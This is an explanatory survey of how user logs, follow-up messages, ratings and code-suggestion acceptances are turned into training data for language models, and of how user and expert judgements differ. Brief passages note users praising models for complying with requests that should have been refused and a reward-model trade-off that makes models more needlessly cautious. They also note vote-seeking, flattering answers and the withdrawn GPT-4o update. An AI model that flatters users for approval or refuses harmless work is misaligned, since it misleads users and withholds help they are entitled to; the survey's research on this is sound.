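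*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether human-written prompts are still necessary when models write the answers. It separates writing prompts from writing answers, two roles that other comparisons merge, but it doesn't include human answers. Experiments with different teachers, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 in the OpenThoughts project, kept the questions the same but compared only models with each other.

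Meta's check of 180 examples compared human and model answers to the same prompts, but not models trained on those answers. The difference matters because the stronger problem-solver is not always the better teacher, as the OpenThoughts tests showed. An expert's answer may likewise be more accurate than a model's but teach less if it skips steps that seem obvious to the expert or relies on facts the model being trained has never learned.

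## How records of user conversations are turned into training data

User interaction logs record what people asked a model, what it answered and how they reacted. These logs grow as people use the model, whereas developers must spend more to get more expert annotation. Developers can keep the prompts and collect new answers, use the logged answers as demonstrations, treat users' follow-up messages as judgements of the answers, or turn ratings, edits and acceptances into rewards.

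Companies rarely publish their logs, so most open research relies on two collections, each of about a million conversations. WildChat contains conversations with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to record them. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research group's site where people could try out and compare chatbots. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes LMSYS users as mainly testing the models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more odd or ill-defined tasks. WildChat is closer to everyday use. Both collections consist largely of answers from 2023 models, which limits what a current model can learn by copying them.

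### Keeping the prompts or copying the answers

The most cautious way to use a log is to keep only the prompts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The prompts show what real users ask for, and an expert or a newer model can write a better answer than the one the user received.

Real prompts are also varied. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 requests from each of three datasets and measured the average distance in meaning between requests in the same dataset. It was 0.865 for WildChat, 0.848 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for HH-RLHF.

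Developers can make useful demonstrations by generating new answers to logged prompts. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the requests, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the results. Its score on WildBench, a test of difficult requests from real users, rose from −19.0 to 56.2. The same method raised Vicuna 7B's score only from 26.0 to 28.7, so Mistral probably made most of its gain because it had previously learned so little about being an assistant.

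Vicuna was trained to copy logged answers from ChatGPT. In early 2023, people were posting their ChatGPT conversations on a website called ShareGPT, and a team from several universities fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 of them. The team reported that Vicuna had about 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. That rating may overstate Vicuna's quality, because imitation models pick up ChatGPT's style more readily than its knowledge. Still, copying made sense at the time, because ChatGPT's answers were much better than anything LLaMA could write on its own.

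Fine-tuning on the same logs made a recent model worse. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the logged answers in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers selected because the users' follow-ups contained feedback. Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges its answers against a reference model's, fell from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, fell from 81.9 to 73.2 per cent.

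The logged answers in WildFeedback came from older models, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so it is an especially poor set to imitate. A log of good answers by a current model might do no harm, but a developer would still need to identify the good answers. Most attempts to do this start from what users wrote after each answer.

### How often users give feedback

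Published estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains differ widely. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort users' messages and found that 26.5 per cent were new attempts at the same request with some feedback in them. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had another model sort 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive.

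The two studies calculate their shares from different totals, and correcting for this widens the gap. Jin and colleagues' total includes the first message of each conversation, which cannot contain feedback on an answer, and these messages made up 27.1 per cent of the total. Excluding them raises the share with feedback from 26.5 to about 36 per cent, roughly twice the negative share that Peng and colleagues found.

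Most of the difference comes from what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues included any message that refined the request or added a clarification, even if the user did not complain. Peng and colleagues counted only messages that explicitly expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. When they read a sample by hand, about 14 per cent of the neutral messages were follow-up questions related to the answer. Counting these as feedback would raise their share of messages with feedback from 18 to about 29 per cent.

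Liu and colleagues found far more when they labelled every user message in 34 WildChat conversations by hand, but they included rephrased requests and requests for missing detail. Every row of the table except the first gives counts of follow-up messages.

| Who did the sorting | What counted as feedback | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all messages | Refinements, clarifications and criticism | 26.5% |
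| GPT-4o, follow-ups only | The same | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Explicit satisfaction or dissatisfaction | 18% |
| The researchers | Praise, corrections, rephrasing, requests for missing detail | 92% |

The 34 conversations were longer than usual, which also raised the share, because people tend to leave once they get what they want, and those who keep writing about the same task are often trying to fix something. Jin and colleagues found that new attempts with feedback made up 83 per cent of messages after the fifth turn.

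Follow-up questions are also hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues treat "Could you provide more details?" as a sign that the answer fell short. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of interest, and therefore as mildly positive. The same message could lead to an answer being labeled a bad example in one dataset and a good one in the other.

By either count, only 1 to 2 per cent of follow-ups contain explicit praise, so logs provide many more examples of answers to avoid than to imitate. WildFeedback kept only about 3 per cent of WildChat's conversations, though even a small share of a large company's traffic would be a lot of data.

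### Using the follow-up to rewrite the answer

If a user writes that an answer needs figures, a model can usually produce a version with figures. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a training method on this, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o finds follow-ups that contain feedback on the previous answer.
2. The model rewrites that answer to take account of the feedback. The rewrite $y^+$ becomes the preferred answer and the earlier version $y^-$ the rejected one.
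3. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short description of their preferences, called a persona $p$.
4. A reward model scores both versions, and the team discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower. A further filter removes pairs of poor overall quality.
5. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

For a conversation $x$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right).$$

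The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the rewrite more than that of the earlier answer, with both changes measured relative to the reference policy. Because the persona is part of the input, the model can learn that one user likes figures without giving figures to everyone.

For the many requests that have no useful follow-up, a second version of RLHI samples 64 answers and scores them with an existing reward model that is given the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the training pair. The preference therefore comes from the reward model, and the user supplies only the prompt and the history behind the persona.

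To avoid training Llama on GPT's output, the team removed ChatGPT's answers from WildChat and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write replacements. This makes the conversations less natural, because the users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, and their complaints may not fit the Llama answers they now follow.

The table compares both versions of RLHI with controls that lack the user's contribution. In UserEval, OpenAI's o3 model imitates the user and compares each answer with ChatGPT's original one. The other two columns show results from standard tests that also use model judges.

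| Training | UserEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Users' follow-ups to an answer account for less than a third of the improvement from guided rewriting: 5.7 of 19.5 points on UserEval and half a point of 14.3 on AlpacaEval. Personas also helped most on UserEval, as expected, because it tests how well answers suit a particular person. On AlpacaEval, the generic reward model had already produced nearly all of the gain.

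In a study with ten participants, they preferred the two RLHI models' answers to the original Llama's in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of comparisons. These results show that the procedure as a whole worked, but not how much of the improvement came from the users' feedback.

Guided rewriting depended heavily on filtering, gaining 23.4 points on the user-based evaluation with it and only 2.5 without it. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did worse than DPO on the pairs, which suggests that the rejected answers carry useful information. Variety among users also helped, since data from 1,268 people gave better results than the same amount from ten.

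The paper also reports that user feedback improves reasoning, raising average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but the users in this experiment were simulated. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty maths solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The comments could identify the faulty steps because the annotators had already found them, so the experiment tests the effect of careful annotation rewritten as chat messages. Real users who ask for help with a problem often can't locate the error.

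### Learning from the next message without a rewrite

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a form of self-distillation that compares how likely a model is to write an answer with and without the user's reaction in its context. They leave out the rewriting and the reward model.

Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message. The researchers run the model on the answer twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with $o$ added as a "future user message" to take into account. Each token $y_t$ of the answer then gets the advantage

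$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,o,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, always given the prompt without $o$. The model thus learns to answer as if it already knew what the user would say next.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer and complains when the model adds an explanation. If the complaint lowers the probability of the explanation's first word from 60 to 6 per cent, that word gets an advantage of $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3. The probability of "yes" might rise from 80 to 90 per cent, giving that word an advantage of about +0.12. The update therefore mainly affects the part of the answer that caused the complaint, whereas a single score for the whole answer would not show which part was at fault.

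The method needs no separate step to decide whether a message contains feedback. If the user changes the subject, the message hardly changes the probabilities the model assigns to its previous answer, so the advantages stay close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the advantages summed over an answer equal the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term.

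In theory, the method trains on answers that the current model wrote, but in the experiments on real logs, the answers came from WildChat and were written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The team used about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the score before and after training. Arena-Hard covers hard prompts, mostly in maths and programming, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

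| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 / 46.1 | 81.9 / 83.2 | 9.0 / 7.8 | 58.1 / 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 / 51.9 | 83.9 / 85.0 | 14.0 / 15.5 | 62.5 / 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 / 50.7 | 83.9 / 84.5 | 14.0 / 13.4 | 62.5 / 62.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT, WildFeedback | 34.3 / 35.2 | 80.2 / 80.6 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 23.7 / 24.0 |
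| Olmo 3 7B after DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 / 51.8 | 80.2 / 80.4 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 28.4 / 28.7 |

Style and instruction following improved in every row, but usually by one or two points. The exception is Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score rose by 8.2 points while its score on hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Qwen3-8B's score on hard prompts also fell when the conversations were a random sample from WildChat rather than from WildFeedback.

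Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret the user's follow-up message. A small model may know how to shorten its answer after a complaint about length, but not how to fix a program after a report that it crashed. That would fit the pattern of larger gains in style than on difficult tasks. They also acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules.

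### A reward model trained on users' reactions

Both of these methods use follow-ups to change answers in the log. Peng and colleagues instead train a reward model, WildReward, which can score new answers to any prompt. In their data, users wrote the prompts, ChatGPT wrote the answers, and another model inferred users' judgements from their reactions.

That model, gpt-oss-120b, sorts each follow-up into one of five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and assigns the neutral middle level when the evidence is weak. Peng and colleagues then relabel a neutral message as positive if it is close in time and topic to a positive one, which adds about 12,310 examples. They also correct the label if a user complained because the model had rightly refused a harmful request. They discard the remaining neutral messages, which leaves 186,000 rated answers at four levels.

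Let $s$ be an answer's level, from 1 to 4, and let $P_k$ be the probability the reward model gives to a level above $k$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbf 1(s>k)\log P_k+\mathbf 1(s\le k)\log(1-P_k)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The final score is

$$R=1+P_1+P_2+P_3,$$

which is the level that the model expects on average. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.6. Unlike the usual training on pairs, this requires only one answer per prompt, which is all that an ordinary log contains.

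The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7 per cent on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer is correct but less polished. The best of the eight older reward models in the paper's comparison scored 62.8. On RewardBench, a more general test, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0, compared with 95.1 for the best model. Peng and colleagues suggest that users dislike long answers that turn out to be wrong, so a model trained on their reactions gives less weight to how an answer looks.

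Expert comparisons still seem to produce stronger reward models than user conversations do. WildReward averaged 77.2 per cent across its three RM-Bench scores and scored 66.0 on JudgeBench, while NVIDIA's models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4 and 73.7. The two projects used different base models, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

A few wrong labels can make a reward model much less safe. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 complaints about justified refusals, 0.3 per cent of the dataset. When they retrained the 4-billion-parameter reward model without this correction, it preferred the refusal of a harmful request only 28.5 per cent of the time, down from 90.4. But when a request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer 97.0 per cent of the time, up from 72.0. The correction therefore made the model safer but also more needlessly cautious.

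In a training test of WildReward, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts from a public dataset. WildReward scored the answers, and Llama was trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an older reward model did the scoring. When the answers came from the original model rather than the version being trained, the average reached only 58.6. Unlike a fixed set of logged user reactions, a reward model can judge new answers throughout training.

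### Evidence that feedback can mislead

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical, and first question how well a model can detect feedback. They compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own in fully annotated conversations. The model found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Larger classifiers may do better. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of gpt-oss-120b's labels by hand and found most of its positive and negative labels correct, though this check is weaker evidence of how much feedback the model missed.

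When Liu and colleagues read examples of praise, they found users praising models for answering requests that should have been refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users did so to encourage a model to go further. In both datasets, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than requests chosen at random. A developer who trained a model on all the praised answers would therefore include some answers to requests that should have been refused.

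The team also tested whether the content of negative feedback improves demonstrations. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for 20,000 WildChat answers that had drawn negative feedback, either with or without seeing the user's complaint. They also tried KTO, a method that raises the probability of praised answers and lowers that of criticised ones, without needing pairs of answers to compare. The table gives the scores of Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, in that order. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-turn questions, and the WildBench sample has 500 longer, more complex questions.

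| Training data from WildChat | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| Logged answers, sorted by praise and criticism (KTO) | 6.15 / 5.08 | 24.3 / 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew criticism | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| The same, written with the criticism in view | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

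Using the users' criticism gave the best results on MT-Bench but much worse results on WildBench than ignoring it. Data from LMSYS-Chat-1M led to a similar drop on WildBench. Picking requests at random and ignoring the users' reactions would have given better WildBench results.

One likely reason is that follow-ups often add something the first request did not contain. If someone asks for a poem, then asks for it to be about their dog, an answer rewritten using the second message will be about a dog. Fine-tuning on the first request paired with the rewritten answer teaches the model to add things the user didn't ask for. Liu and colleagues suggest that this harms scores on WildBench because the benchmark's requests are already detailed and clear. On vague requests, guessing what the user left out may help.

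These results conflict with RLHI less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues gave the model the user's persona, dropped rewrites that scored worse than the original, and trained on pairs rather than on the rewrites alone. Their rewriter was also the model being trained, while GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than the models that had written the logged answers. A complaint about a weaker model's answer is less useful to a stronger model that can already answer well from the request alone.

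### Filtering out careless users and misplaced comments

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user knows what the request was for, but has little reason to read both answers carefully. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how carefully each user chooses. The company generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then tracks how often each user picks the stronger model's answer.

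If attentive people prefer model A with probability $\mu$, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

An attentiveness of 0 means picking at random, and 1 means choosing as an attentive person would. With $\mu=0.74$, someone who picks A 62 per cent of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The full method doesn't need the text of the prompts or answers, and uses an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users.

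In Cai and Li's simulations, 400 users each compared 50 pairs of answers. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 63 to 67 per cent in one setting and from 67 to 68 per cent in another. Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then picked each side equally often.

A reward model simulated the attentive users, so the study shows that the estimate works if people behave as assumed. Few users may make 50 comparisons, and even after 50, chance alone moves a random chooser's share by about 7 percentage points either way. Like REALM's weighting of paid annotators, the estimate can also penalise unusual taste, because a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive.

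Even an attentive user's comment may not deserve to change how the model answers everyone. This is the problem that Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address. Their method, SLIFT, published in August 2026, has the model split each follow-up into separate points and compare each with the original task:

- A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the original request has to satisfy it, as with a factual correction or a length limit the user had already set.
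- It is a "Spec" if some valid answers satisfy it and others don't, as with a wish for an analogy from the kitchen.
- It is "Null" if it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, as with a request for an unrelated poem.

SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the same model. The Generalist learns only from Fixes, by a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation. At each token, let $p^G$ be its distribution, $p^H$ the original model's distribution after reading the Fixes, and $p^B$ the original model's distribution without them. Training minimises the average of

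$$\mathrm{KL}(p^G\,\|\,p^H)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p^G\,\|\,p^B).$$

The first term trains the model to make the correction, and the second keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. The other add-on, the Specialist, is trained on Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or specifies what to add. This way, the model can learn that analogies sometimes help without putting one in every answer.

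In the feedback dataset built for WildReward, only 19 per cent of the points Qwen3-8B extracted were Fixes. 43 per cent were Specs and 38 per cent were Null, although Peng and colleagues had already removed the neutral messages. If this sorting is roughly right, methods that treat a whole follow-up as a correction often teach the model the wrong thing, which would help explain the drop on WildBench.

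Real feedback produced modest gains. With Ministral 3 14B, SLIFT raised the IFEval score by 3.8 points and the AlpacaEval score by 2.5, and left the MMLU-Pro score almost unchanged. Sending Fixes and Specs through the same add-on lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.7 points, which supports keeping them separate.

Li and colleagues also compared feedback from real and simulated users. They called feedback fully usable if it concerned the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Feedback was fully usable in 97.0 per cent of tasks with simulated users and 50.4 per cent of tasks with real ones. Adjusting for task type narrowed the gap only slightly. Experiments with simulated users, such as RLHI's reasoning test and those of Cai and Li, are therefore likely to give better results than a company would get from its own customers.

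Sometimes a model cannot distinguish mistaken feedback from correct feedback that contains new information. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the signal-or-noise dilemma. Its system, UNO, turns users' comments into rules for better answers and groups similar cases. The model then generates its own rules from the request alone. If these are close to the users' rules, UNO trains an add-on to answer such requests directly. If they are far apart, it trains a critic that only suggests revisions to a draft, so that mistaken feedback does less harm. A drawback is that the feedback a model most needs, which supplies information it lacks, has the least direct effect on it.

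### Logs as a supplement to demonstrations

Jin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Kleine Buening and colleagues started from Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models that already followed instructions. All of these models had undergone SFT on curated demonstrations, and most had also had preference training. The experiments therefore show what logs can add to a finished or nearly finished assistant, but not that logs could replace curated demonstrations in training one.

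The methods also depend on that earlier training. A model has to interpret a complaint correctly before it can rewrite its answer or re-evaluate it in light of the complaint, and a pretrained text predictor is poor at interpreting complaints. Of the models that Kleine Buening and colleagues tested, the one closest to the initial policy of RLHF had been through SFT but not DPO. Its AlpacaEval score rose by less than a point.

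Liu and colleagues' Mistral 7B had the lowest scores before training and gained a great deal from logged prompts. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the new answers, so the log replaced only the people who write prompts. None of these studies tested whether adding user data to SFT gives a better starting point for a separate RLHF stage.

### Acceptances as rewards at Cursor

Code editor logs contain a clearer signal than conversation logs because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Cursor's editor suggests the next change as a programmer types. According to a September 2025 Cursor blog post, the company shows users suggestions from the model it is training and uses their reactions as rewards for reinforcement learning.

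In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Since this kind of training needs reactions to the current policy, Cursor released new versions often. It said that it took one and a half to two hours to put a version into use and collect the data for the next step.

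Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. This implies about the same number of accepted suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions rather than more useful code. The figures come from Cursor itself, without an independent check, and an accepted suggestion may still contain a bug that the programmer finds later.

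Ratings in general-purpose chatbots are harder to use this way because they are rarer and reflect whether an answer pleased the user. OpenAI partly blamed such ratings for problems with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

### What users have agreed to

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. People who posted on ShareGPT chose to make their conversations public, but mostly to show them to other people rather than to train a model. What a developer may use from company logs depends on the terms of service, which differ between consumer and business accounts.

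Under its published policy as of 2025, OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. It does not train on data from business accounts or its API by default. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with the feedback buttons, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms and asked users of its free and paid personal plans to choose whether it could train on their new and resumed conversations. The setting was on by default. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if users agree and for 30 days if they don't. These terms don't apply to business and API customers. Cursor offers a privacy mode in which it does not train on a customer's code.

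Even when a user consents to sharing a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. This makes the logged answers riskier for another developer to use than the user's prompts.

Excluding business accounts makes lawyers, doctors and engineers who use a model through their employer less likely to appear in the logs. Consumer logs therefore probably under-represent the specialist work that developers pay experts to do.

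## Where users' approval and experts' judgement differ

A user knows what the request was for, whether the answer made sense to them and sometimes whether it worked. An expert can check whether the answer is correct and may recognise a danger that the user would miss. Training on either group's judgements rewards the qualities that group can recognise.

### A wrong answer that reads well

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the health site HealthTap. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor answered no. The usual cause is a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a tube that drains the air so the lung can expand again. A language model answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

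The model's answer is short, clear and suitably cautious in tone, so the person who asked might well give it a thumbs-up. A doctor would mark it down because it doesn't rule out the wrong treatment and never mentions the collapsed lung. A reward model would learn to favour such answers if trained on the thumbs-up, but to penalise them if trained on the doctor's verdict. However, the doctor can't tell whether the patient understood the reply, or whether a surgeon had already suggested the operation.

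Four doctors rated the model's answers to 150 such questions, and 44 per cent fell into the low-accuracy group, which includes answers that most of the doctors marked only as "maybe" accurate. Members of the public then read a selection of answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the low-accuracy ones about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' own, and were about as willing to follow the advice in either. Length does not explain this, since the low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' 47.

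The accuracy ratings did not measure how easy the answers were to understand, and on this the public rated the model's answers about a quarter of a point higher than the doctors' on a five-point scale. However, the public lacked a doctor's training, and because they had not asked the questions themselves, they also lacked a real user's knowledge of the situation.

### How often users and experts agree

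On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor sends a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked these votes by having two experts judge 160 randomly chosen comparisons again. The experts were Berkeley graduate students but not specialists in the subject of every prompt. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts online.

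The table gives the share of comparisons on which two judges agreed. The figures in brackets are our own estimate of how often they would have agreed if they had voted independently, given how often each preferred GPT-4 Turbo overall. The estimate ignores ties.

| Judges | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
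| Users and expert 2 | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |

The team concluded that the votes were of decent quality and attributed most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Users chose the stronger model in 81.2 per cent of comparisons with Llama 2, while the experts chose it in 89.4 and 86.9 per cent. But the team's explanation depends on the experts being right, and some users may have rejected an accurate answer because it wasn't what they had asked for.

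The bracketed figures show that much of the agreement comes from pairing a strong model with a weaker one, because any two judges who usually prefer GPT-4 Turbo will usually agree. The results are therefore little evidence of how well users and experts agree on close comparisons, which are the ones that matter late in training, when the policy's answers are all fairly good. The experts also did not always agree with each other more than with the users. In the comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo, expert 2 agreed with the users more often than with expert 1.

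### Votes for presentation

Users also respond to how an answer looks. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They modelled the probability that answer A beats answer B as

$$\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f\gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big),$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the answers in some feature $f$, such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature. It is the same formula as for a reward model trained on pairs, with presentation split off from the rest.

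With all the features included in the analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0 per cent higher odds of winning. The corresponding figures were 16.8 per cent for vocabulary variety and 8.3 per cent for length. An 11 per cent rise in the odds increases an even chance of winning to about 52.6 per cent, which is a small effect on a single vote. But adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers several developers have used as demonstrations, fell 48 places.

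Users may have been right to like those answers, because bold text can make an answer easier to follow and a longer one may be more complete. The adjusted rankings did not clearly match outside tests of ability better than the raw ones did. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both sets of rankings.

Experts largely share these tastes. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each trait, the table shows how closely a judge's choices matched picking the answer with more of it, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation beyond chance.

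| Trait of the answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

Experts, non-experts and the model judge all favoured the same traits, experts least strongly and the model most strongly. Replacing non-experts with experts would therefore weaken the preference for long, formatted answers without removing it, and replacing people with a model judge might strengthen it. The MultiPref annotators judged responses to other people's prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of expertise better than the Arena study did but leaves out what users know about their own requests.

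Findeis and colleagues found that in Chatbot Arena votes, confident statements counted in an answer's favour (0.10) almost as much as factual correctness (0.11), while admitting uncertainty counted slightly against it (−0.05). A Gemini model judged which answer had more of each trait, so the correctness figure depends on how accurately that model identified the more correct answer.

They also compared the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that competed on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version's responses were almost always longer and more enthusiastic. We would expect this from a model tuned to win votes, but the comparison cannot show how Meta trained it.

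### Who the voters are

The Chatbot Arena team expected its voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. They may still come from many countries. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, reports 11,650 users in 136 countries, with 18.7 per cent in the United States and 9.9 per cent in Russia. But a user's country doesn't indicate their age, education or occupation, and sites that don't ask for these details can't correct for imbalances in them.

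*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used a more controlled sample of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced across 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants, so their employer benefits from the view that website volunteers are unrepresentative.

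People's preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of these differences are due to chance, because many of the 28 models were too close to separate statistically.

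Participants in Petrova and colleagues' study also compared the models on specific qualities. They declared a tie on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" 65 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the time on the overall winner. Perhaps both models usually behaved safely, or perhaps participants could not tell whether they did. Either way, the overall votes can have contained little information about safety, and a reward model trained on such votes would learn little about it.

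PRISM is a dataset of about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, with demographic details for each annotator. Findeis and colleagues compared its annotators' preferences with Arena users' votes. Both groups preferred long, confident and accurate answers, but PRISM's annotators liked more polite and less casual language. This difference could be due to the people, the topics or both.

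### Users' standards rise over time

Even the same voter's standards may change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share who called both bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1 per cent.

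Harder prompts, new kinds of voters and changes to the website did not explain the rise. It also appeared among votes from the same network address, the closest available way to follow one person. It probably happened because people had got used to better models.

In the team's account, a voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_A,q_B)<r,$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities that the voter perceives and $r$ is the lowest quality they will accept. If $r$ rises, more pairs fail. Choosing the better answer only requires comparing $q_A$ with $q_B$, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

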